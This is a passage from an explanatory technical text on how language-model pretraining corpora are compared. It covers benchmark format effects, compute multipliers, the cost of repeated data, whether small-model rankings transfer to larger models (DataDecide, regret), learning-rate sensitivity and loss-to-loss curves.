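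Answering multiple-choice questions with a letter is a real skill, but a developer can teach it after pretraining with little compute, so it is a weak reason to prefer one corpus over another.

Nezhurina and colleagues left out one task at a time to check whether any single task decides their ranking. Nemotron-CC-HQ stayed first and DCLM-baseline second every time. This check can't show how much the lead depends on the letter format, because at least one of the two tests that use it always remains in the average.

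### Openly licensed corpora

*MixtureVitae* shows the same effect more strongly. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built the corpus to limit copyright risk. It combines 211 billion tokens of openly licensed text, government documents and machine-written material, including mathematics problems, instructions and older language tasks that they converted to multiple choice.

After 300 billion tokens, the model trained on MixtureVitae scored 39% on MMLU and 49% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 26% and 21% for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The MixtureVitae model's average over eleven tasks, including those two, was 0.6 points lower than the FineWeb-Edu model's. On the other nine tasks, it averaged 58.7%, 5.3 points below the FineWeb-Edu model's 64.0%.

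Nguyen and colleagues take their results as evidence that a capable model doesn't need indiscriminately scraped, copyrighted text. The results support this for multiple-choice exams, and they also report a large lead in mathematics and programming. But on HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, models trained on MixtureVitae did no better than those trained on Comma-0.1, another openly licensed corpus, and both did worse than models trained on the ordinary web corpora.

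Comma-0.1 is the training mixture from *The Common Pile v0.1*. In that paper's short training runs, it scored higher than The Pile and OSCAR on MMLU and ARC but lower on everyday tasks. In the much longer open-sci-ref runs, its average is about four points below The Pile's. Openly licensed text contains relatively few of the recipes, repair guides and personal stories that help models with everyday tasks.

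### Three web corpora at four model sizes

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of three open corpora, tested as sources of English web text for an Arabic language model. The team trained models of four sizes on each corpus, using 20 tokens per parameter and the same settings throughout, and averaged zero-shot scores over eleven English tests.

| Model size | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 | Corpus 3 | Best minus worst |
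|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 38.83 | 39.70 | 39.03 | 0.87 |
| 256M | 39.34 | 40.24 | 40.03 | 0.90 |
| 590M | 40.66 | 41.73 | 41.18 | 1.07 |
| 1.3B | 41.85 | 43.50 | 43.82 | 1.97 |

The paper doesn't name the corpora. Its descriptions of Corpus 2 and Corpus 3 would fit FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, but this is a guess.

The choice of corpus changed scores by one to two points, much less than the ten points between The Pile and Nemotron-CC-HQ. One reason is that all three are fairly modern web corpora. Another is that the models were small and briefly trained, and their average scores were not far above the roughly 36% expected from random guessing on these tests. Seed noise could also explain some of the gaps, since the team trained only one model per combination.

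The average is a little odd because it includes CrowS-Pairs, which measures social bias by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence. A higher score on that test normally means a more biased model.

The Jais team chose Corpus 3 because it gave the best Arabic scores at 1.3 billion parameters, 41.39% compared with 40.80% for Corpus 2. The corpora are mainly English, so the team read this as a sign of better transfer between languages. But the lead is only 0.6 points, and Corpus 1 had the highest Arabic score at two of the four model sizes.

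The team also tested how much the text at the end of training matters by changing the data mixture for only the last 10% of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's training run. The average English score changed by −0.9 to +0.2 points, even though one mixture was 80% mathematics and another was 80% Arabic.

### Corpus, architecture and longer training compared

BigScience's experiments are useful here because the team measured many kinds of changes with one set of benchmarks. Le Scao and colleagues started from the same model design with 1.3 billion parameters and usually changed one thing at a time:

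| Change | Training text | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR replaced by C4 | – | 41.72 | 42.77 | +1.05 |
| English replaced by 13 languages | OSCAR | 41.72 | 38.55 | −3.17 |
| 300 billion tokens instead of 112 billion | The Pile | 42.79 | 43.46 | +0.67 |
| ALiBi instead of learned position encoding | OSCAR | 41.71 | 43.70 | +1.99 |
| Rotary instead of learned position encoding | OSCAR | 41.71 | 41.46 | −0.25 |
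| SwiGLU instead of GELU activation | The Pile | 42.79 | 42.95 | +0.16 |
| Extra normalisation layer after the input | The Pile | 43.46 | 42.24 | −1.22 |
| 13 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens | OSCAR | 41.72 | 47.09 | +5.37 |

(An activation is the function that a network applies to its intermediate values. The last row changes both model size and token count.)

Changing the position encoding helped about twice as much as moving from OSCAR to C4, and moving to C4 helped more than nearly tripling the training on The Pile. This order is uncertain because the noise in a difference between two runs is about one point. Only the loss from adding other languages and the gain from the much larger model are clearly larger than that noise.

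The ALiBi result also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Jais 2* reports controlled experiments in which rotary encoding consistently beat ALiBi, the opposite of what BigScience found. The team had used ALiBi in the first Jais model and then switched to rotary encoding. The gain from an architectural change can depend on the rest of the model, just as the gain from a new corpus depends on the benchmark.

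The multilingual model's drop in score is the largest effect of training text in the table. Both models trained on 112 billion tokens of OSCAR, so the multilingual one had far less English, which naturally lowers its scores on English tests. These tests don't measure what it gained in the other twelve languages.

Training on more tokens raised scores much more in open-sci-ref than in BigScience. Going from 300 billion to 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu raised the open-sci-ref average by 3.3 points, about as much as FineWeb-Edu's lead over The Pile. One likely reason for the difference between the studies is that BigScience's average includes many tasks that small models can barely do. Point gains are therefore not directly comparable across studies.

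Training settings can matter as much as the corpus. Open-sci-ref's C4 model scores 54.8% over eight tasks and Hugging Face's scores 50.6%, a gap of 4.1 points, even though open-sci-ref's model trained on 50 billion fewer tokens. The gap between the two teams' FineWeb-Edu models is only 0.8 points. The teams' models differ in architecture, tokenizer and learning rate, and it isn't clear which of these raised the C4 score so much. Comparing open-sci-ref's C4 model with Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu model would put C4 ahead by 0.6 points, although FineWeb-Edu beats or ties with C4 when both models come from the same team.

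### How a better corpus can save compute

Because points mean different things in different studies, researchers often express a gain as saved compute. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens needs about 10²² operations.

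To find the saving, researchers train models on a baseline corpus with several budgets and plot the scores against compute. They then look up how much compute the baseline needs to reach the new corpus's score:

compute multiplier = compute needed with the baseline corpus ÷ compute used with the new corpus.

The Jais scores provide a simple example. With 590 million parameters, Corpus 2 gave an average of 41.73%. Corpus 1 needed 1.3 billion parameters to reach 41.85%. As each model had 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, and the multiplier is

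(1,300 ÷ 590)² = 4.9.

Choosing Corpus 2 thus saved about four-fifths of the compute, although the 590-million-parameter models differed by only 1.1 points. Small models improve slowly with size on these tests, so matching a modest gain by training a larger model can take a lot of compute. For the same reason, a little noise in the scores can change the multiplier a great deal.

In open-sci-ref, FineWeb-Edu scored 56.6% after 300 billion tokens and 59.9% after 1 trillion, which corresponds to about 6.3 points for every tenfold increase in compute. DCLM-baseline reached about 59% after 300 billion. By interpolation, FineWeb-Edu would need

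10^((59 − 56.6) ÷ 6.3) = 2.4

times as much compute to match it. DCLM-baseline's score is rounded to a whole point, so any multiplier between 2 and 3 would fit, even before allowing for seed noise.

The choice of tasks affects compute multipliers even more than it affects point leads. After 1 trillion tokens, Nemotron-CC-HQ leads FineWeb-Edu by 6.8 points over eleven tasks. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would need about twelve times as much compute to catch up if it kept improving at the same rate. Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the lead falls to 2.0 points and the multiplier to about 2.2. Both multipliers are rough because they extend a line through only two measurements, but the difference between them is large.

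Nezhurina and colleagues also compare their best model, trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, with SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model with the same number of parameters. SmolLM2 averages 66% after training on 11 trillion tokens. The Nemotron-CC-HQ model averages 67% after 1 trillion, with about one-eleventh of the compute. Nezhurina and colleagues call the comparison useful context and not a controlled one, so it does not establish that the corpus is eleven times as efficient.

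SmolLM2 has a different tokenizer, architecture and training procedure. Its developers also changed the data mixture during training and used part of the compute on mathematics and code, which none of the eleven tasks measure. Scores also level off as a model of fixed size trains for longer, so SmolLM2 may have reached a similar score well before training ended. A controlled test would require training open-sci-ref's model on SmolLM2's text with the same settings and measuring the score at several token counts.

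In another of the team's outside comparisons, EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored lower than the FineWeb-Edu models despite using more compute. In the first version of the paper, the team took this as a sign that mixing languages weakens English scores. In the revision, they instead say that EuroLLM differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of its languages.

Compute multipliers also leave out the compute used to make the corpus. The formula counts only the operations for training the final model, not those a large model used to grade pages for FineWeb-Edu or rewrite them for Nemotron-CC-HQ. This extra compute matters less if many developers reuse the corpus.

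### The cost of repeating filtered text

A strict filter leaves less text, and a long training run may then have to go through it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this costs with more than 400 models, mostly trained on C4. Suppose a corpus has U unique tokens and the model sees them again R times after the first pass. They found that the training is worth about as much as

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15))

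fresh tokens. The value of 15 comes from fitting the formula to their runs.

| Passes through the text | Worth as many fresh tokens as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 pass |
| 2 | 2.0 passes |
| 4 | 3.7 passes |
| 8 | 6.6 passes |
| 16 | 10.5 passes |
| Unlimited | 16 passes |

Training for up to four passes through the same text works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. In a test of models with 8.7 billion parameters, much larger than those considered here, four passes through 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one pass through 178 billion. Scores on language tasks did not differ significantly.

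Repetition can't have hurt C4's results much in open-sci-ref. C4 has about 156 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token run goes through it almost twice, which is equivalent to training on about 296 billion fresh tokens. C4 would be far too small for a run as long as SmolLM2's, because training on it could never be equivalent to more than about 2.5 trillion fresh tokens, however often it was repeated.

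Muennighoff and colleagues also tested two filters, using models with 4.2 billion parameters trained on 84 billion tokens. The first kept the quarter of a 178-billion-token corpus that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Training on that quarter for almost two passes improved the scores. The second filter removed every document that shared a passage of 100 characters with another. This left 21 billion tokens, and training on them for four passes didn't help.

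Repeating the data is probably not why deduplication failed to help. By the team's formula, four passes through 21 billion tokens should train a model about as well as 78 billion fresh tokens, only 7% less than the full budget. C4's creators had already removed repeated three-sentence passages, so there was less to gain from deduplicating it again. Filtering worked better on a noisier corpus, and the team recommends it for such text. Developers who are short of text can also add code, since replacing up to half of the English with Python didn't lower the average score on language tasks.

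A much stricter filter can leave too little text to train on. If only 10 billion tokens survived and a developer needed 1 trillion, the model would have to train on the same text a hundred times, which would help about as much as 160 billion fresh tokens. At the rate FineWeb-Edu's scores improved in open-sci-ref, the lost training would lower scores by about five points, so the filter would have to raise them by more than five to be worthwhile. FineWeb-Edu's filter removed more than nine-tenths of FineWeb but left about 1.4 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 1 trillion without repeating a page.

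## Do rankings from small models hold for larger ones?

Developers who compare corpora with small models usually want to choose a corpus for a much larger model, which they can often afford to train only once. Training a model with 150 million parameters on 15 billion tokens takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train one with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, so a developer could test 25 corpora at the smaller size with about half the compute of one larger run.

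Comparing corpora on small models saves compute, but the results are useful only if the ranking holds for larger models. It could change for several reasons. On a hard test, small models may all score near chance, so their order is random. Difficult text might help a larger model much more than a small one. Larger models also train on more tokens, so a strictly filtered corpus that was big enough for a short test may have to be repeated many times in the final run. Finally, the training settings that suit a small model on one corpus may not suit a large model on another.

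### Early evidence on The Pile, C4 and OSCAR

BigScience needed its results to hold for a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and Le Scao and colleagues wrote that their ranking of the three corpora "transfers to larger scales". Their evidence was one model with 13 billion parameters, which the team had trained on 300 billion tokens of OSCAR during engineering tests. It averaged 47.09% on the BigScience tasks, while Curie, an OpenAI model they believed had only 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 49.28%. They blamed their model's lower score on the low quality of OSCAR's English text.

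This comparison can't show that a ranking holds for larger models, because the team trained no 13-billion-parameter model on C4 or The Pile. The two models also differed in much more than their corpus. OpenAI kept the details of its models secret, so Le Scao and colleagues had to infer Curie's size from its scores and could not confirm how many tokens it was trained on.

Another pair of scores in the same table weakens the case against OSCAR. Babbage, an OpenAI model with an estimated 1.3 billion parameters, scored 45.30%, which is 1.84 points more than BigScience's model of that size after 300 billion tokens of The Pile. OpenAI's models therefore beat BigScience's whether BigScience trained on OSCAR or The Pile. The OSCAR model still lost to a model half its size, which is striking. Poor text may be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

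The RefinedWeb study provides better evidence because it tested the same seven corpora at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Of the 21 pairs of corpora, one was tied at the smaller size and the other 20 had the same winner at both sizes, though tripling a model's size is a mild test. C4 also stayed ahead of OSCAR at both 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters in Muennighoff and colleagues' repeated runs. In the *Jais 2* comparison, however, the corpus that led at the three smaller sizes finished 0.3 points behind another at 1.3 billion parameters. That reversal could easily be noise.

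### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They used three random seeds for every combination, which made 1,050 models and took about 820,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens for the largest models. The researchers completed all three runs of the largest models and used their average score to judge which corpus was better. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs could stop early to save compute.

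The 25 corpora include C4 but not The Pile or OSCAR, so the experiment tests whether small models are a sound way to choose a corpus, but not whether these three corpora rank in the same order in larger models. C4 is also an ingredient of Dolma 1.7, a mixed corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, so it appears inside five versions of Dolma and three blends of Dolma with DCLM-baseline.

To measure success, Magnusson and colleagues used decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs with the same winner at both sizes. Suppose a developer tests four corpora and gets these scores:

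| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| B | 41.6 | 51.8 |
| C | 40.2 | 50.5 |
| D | 40.5 | 48.0 |

Four corpora make six pairs. B ranks above A and D above C in the small models, but both orders are reversed in the large models. The other four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) have the same winner at both sizes, so decision accuracy is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average.

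The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. In about 80% of them, the corpus with the higher average score over ten benchmarks in models with 150 million parameters also scored higher in the largest models. The smaller models used about 2% as much compute. The share of pairs ranked correctly, called decision accuracy, rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It made little difference whether the compute went into finishing a small model or partly training a larger one.

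### Some benchmarks settle early

The average hides large differences between tasks. Heineman and colleagues calculated how often the 150-million-parameter DataDecide models predicted the winner at 1 billion parameters on each benchmark. The table gives decision accuracy in percent, first with ordinary accuracy as the score and then with bits per byte on the correct answer:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Bits per byte |
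|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93 | 93 |
| MMLU | 89 | 92 |
| ARC Challenge | 83 | 95 |
| HellaSwag | 74 | 95 |
| PIQA | 73 | 73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA | 66 | 83 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 55 | 80 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 75 |
| BoolQ | 48 | 62 |

Using ordinary accuracy, a developer could choose a corpus for school science from these small models with some confidence, but would do little better than chance for WinoGrande or BoolQ. On ARC Easy, models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute already gave useful rankings. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, small models were uninformative below a certain amount of compute, and their predictions improved steadily above it.

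For the second column, Heineman and colleagues used the same measure for the small and large models. A high figure for bits per byte therefore means that the ranking by bits per byte holds for the large models, but the ranking by accuracy may not.

In a test that matters more to developers, Magnusson and colleagues ranked the small models by the average probability they gave the correct answer, and the large ones by accuracy. At most small sizes, probability predicted the large models' ranking at least as well as small-model accuracy did, and it was clearly better on five of the ten benchmarks. With 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly the amount needed to train a 10-million-parameter model, continuous measures of this kind gave decision accuracies above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval. Small models solve too few of the programming problems for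 accuracy to be of any use.

Once the small models had more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy usually predicted better than probability. On two mathematics tests, probability helped only when the researchers also ranked the large models by probability. The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, often predicted the winner as well as the probability of the correct option did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how familiar a model is with a task's subject matter.

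### Why extrapolation did not help

A ranking at one size can't anticipate that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. In principle, a developer can solve this by training several sizes on each corpus and extending the trend. The method that Magnusson and colleagues used as their standard has two steps. A curve first relates compute C to the loss on the correct answers:

loss = A ÷ C^α + E.

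An S-shaped curve then turns the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (loss − L₀))) + b.

The researchers fitted the constants separately for each corpus and task, predicted the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each corpus, and chose the corpus with the higher prediction. None of the eight versions of this procedure they tried gave better decisions than ranking models of a single size with the same compute.

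The five most accurate versions missed the true accuracy by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average. An error shared by every corpus doesn't affect the ranking, but if the errors differ between corpora by even half that much, they can reverse the order of two corpora that score as closely as C4 and OSCAR 21.09.

Magnusson and colleagues inferred from the success of the simple ranking that it is fairly rare for one corpus to overtake another as models grow. They also noted that the corpora's curves often crossed, but that real crossings are hard to tell from noise. The result therefore counts against these eight curve-fitting methods, but a better one could still beat the simple ranking.

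### What a wrong choice costs

Decision accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, but a developer cares mostly about the corpus at the top. The cost of choosing badly is called regret:

regret = large-model score of the best corpus − large-model score of the chosen corpus.

In the four-corpus example, the small models rank B first, so the developer loses only 0.2 points. If the ranking had been C, A, B, D, decision accuracy would still have been 67%, but the developer would have chosen C and lost 1.5 points.

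Small models can agree with large ones about which corpus is better in most pairs and still lead a developer to choose the worst corpus. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculated how much worse than the best corpus the chosen one can be at a given level of agreement.

Imagine that small models rank the worst of n corpora first and all the others in the right order. Only the n − 1 pairs that include the worst corpus are wrong, out of n(n − 1) ÷ 2, so

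decision accuracy = 1 − 2 ÷ n.

If a small model ranked the worst of DataDecide's 25 corpora first and the other 24 in the correct order, it would get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%. A developer who chose the top-ranked corpus would still lose 7.6 points, the full gap in average accuracy between the best and worst corpora at 1 billion parameters. Viola found that none of the 13 smaller sizes had a decision accuracy above 89%, so that measure alone can't rule out the worst possible choice at any of them.

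The actual losses in score were smaller. At four of the 13 sizes, a model trained on the top-ranked corpus would have scored at most one point below a model trained on the best one. The gap would have been more than a point at the other nine sizes, and many of the cleaning steps in the earlier experiments raised scores by about one point.

A correlation can be even more misleading. Across all corpora and benchmarks, the scores of the 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the largest models. Viola calculated that, even with this correlation, a developer who picks a separate corpus for each benchmark could lose 12.1 points per benchmark, the largest loss possible. A correlation this high can arise largely because models of every size score higher on easy tests than on hard ones, whatever their corpus.

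Viola provides much of a good reply to this criticism. The calculation covers every mathematically possible ranking, including many that no real experiment would produce. In the DataDecide data, model sizes that ordered more pairs correctly within each benchmark tended to have lower regret on those benchmarks. Viola also treated the largest models' scores as exact. Magnusson and colleagues found that on most tasks, scores from repeated runs on some corpora had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so part of the measured regret may be noise.

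Developers can reduce the risk by training larger models on the few corpora that rank highest with small models, instead of just the top one. The two worst corpora could take the top two places only if small models ranked at least 46 of the 300 pairs incorrectly, which would mean a decision accuracy of at most 85%. At 89%, at least one of the top two corpora must be better than the two worst.

The 80% figure is probably too optimistic for corpora with scores as close as those of C4 and OSCAR 21.09, because small gaps are the most likely to reverse. In the RefinedWeb study, C4 led OSCAR 21.09 by 0.6 points and The Pile by 2.0. If DataDecide's 25 averages were evenly spaced over their 7.6-point range, two corpora picked at random would differ by 2.7 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different benchmarks.

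### One learning rate for every corpus

DataDecide, like the BigScience and RefinedWeb comparisons, used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this seemingly fair method can favor the wrong corpus, because the best settings depend on the text and developers of a large model normally tune them for the corpus they have chosen. On this view, the better corpus is the one that produces the better model when the settings are tuned separately for each.

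One experiment compared DCLM-baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version by training 125-million-parameter models on both, with three seeds and two similar learning rates, each a plausible choice. The original corpus gave a lower loss and a higher average on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the test text by approximately

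change in loss = −aη + bη².

The value of a is larger when training on the corpus moves the model in a direction that also lowers the loss on the test text. The value of b depends on how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and a large b means big steps overshoot. Suppose corpus X has a = 1 and b = 2, while corpus Y has a = 0.8 and b = 1. With a step size of η = 0.1, X lowers the loss by 0.08 and Y by 0.07. With η = 0.3, X lowers it by 0.12 and Y by 0.15, so the ranking reverses even though the texts are the same.

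Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the bη² term negligible. They proved that this preserves the ranking of the corpora in simplified networks that are wide enough. They tested it on 23 corpora, including C4, RefinedWeb and ten mixtures of The Pile's sources, but not OSCAR. The experiments took more than 20,000 training runs because they tuned the larger models separately for each corpus.

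The researchers compared the small and large models' rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.6 in the four-corpus example. At the usual learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75 for all three small model designs. It rose above 0.92 at learning rates below 0.0001.

These correlations are for loss on text from The Pile, which favors the tiny learning rate. At that rate, the result depends mainly on how similar the training text is to the test text, and ten of the 23 corpora were mixtures of the same sources as the test text. Similarity to The Pile is not the whole explanation, though, because the tiny learning rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate measures, including five ordinary benchmarks.

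Wang and colleagues argue that DataDecide's conclusions may apply only to its fixed settings. DataDecide used published rules to adjust the learning rate and batch size to each model size, to avoid differences caused by poor settings, but did not adjust them to each corpus. Its 80% figure therefore describes results when the large model's settings are not tuned to its corpus. Neither paper tested models much larger than 1 billion parameters, so both leave open whether the rankings hold at the sizes that commercial developers train.

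The same objection applies to the older comparisons. BigScience used the same learning rate for The Pile, C4 and OSCAR. The Pile and C4 tied, but another rate could have given either one a small lead. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the learning rate tuned separately for each corpus.

### The same loss can mean different scores

Larger models predict text with lower loss, so another way to estimate their benchmark scores is to measure how scores change as loss falls. If that relationship depends on the corpus but not on model size, researchers can measure it with small models. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes curves that relate losses on different texts and tasks, using six corpora and 11 tasks. Its predictions were noisiest when it used the task losses of models trained on one corpus to predict those of models trained on another.

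Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what changes these curves, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related a model's validation loss, measured on general text, to its test loss, measured only on the correct answers to benchmark questions:

test loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the model's size, context length or learning rate hardly moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually moved it a little, and changing the corpus moved it a lot.

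The table compares three models with 417 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens each. The Pile here is a version without copyrighted text, and lower figures are better:

| Loss | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, average of five collections | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 | 5.55 |
| ARC Easy | 5.73 | 6.25 | 5.96 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.26 |
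| PIQA | 3.96 | 3.76 | 4.18 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 | 4.46 |
| Average of the five tests | 4.04 | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| Average without MMLU | 4.49 | 4.65 | 4.74 |

(The last row is a new calculation from the published losses.)

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss on general text, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest validation loss, partly because one of the five text collections used for validation comes from The Pile, yet its test loss is much higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu model. These differences are a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' main results, which rank corpora by loss on general text.

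However, most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, where a low loss may partly reflect familiarity with the lettered format. Without MMLU, the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 shrinks to 0.16, and C4 moves ahead of The Pile. C4 has the lowest loss on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests of everyday reasoning on which it also beat The Pile in the BigScience study.

If model size doesn't shift these curves, a larger model trained on C4 should follow the same curve to lower losses, and C4's particular strengths should persist. This fits the stable ranking in the RefinedWeb study and doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding about learning rates. A learning rate can change how far a model gets along its curve in a fixed number of tokens without shifting the curve.

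Predicting benchmark accuracy is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to pretraining loss. Even after a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues predicted the loss on the correct answer, which can fall smoothly while accuracy stays the same. One of their models never scored above chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve well. Accuracy also depends on the wrong answers, so a model that assigns higher probabilities to all four options may still choose the same one.
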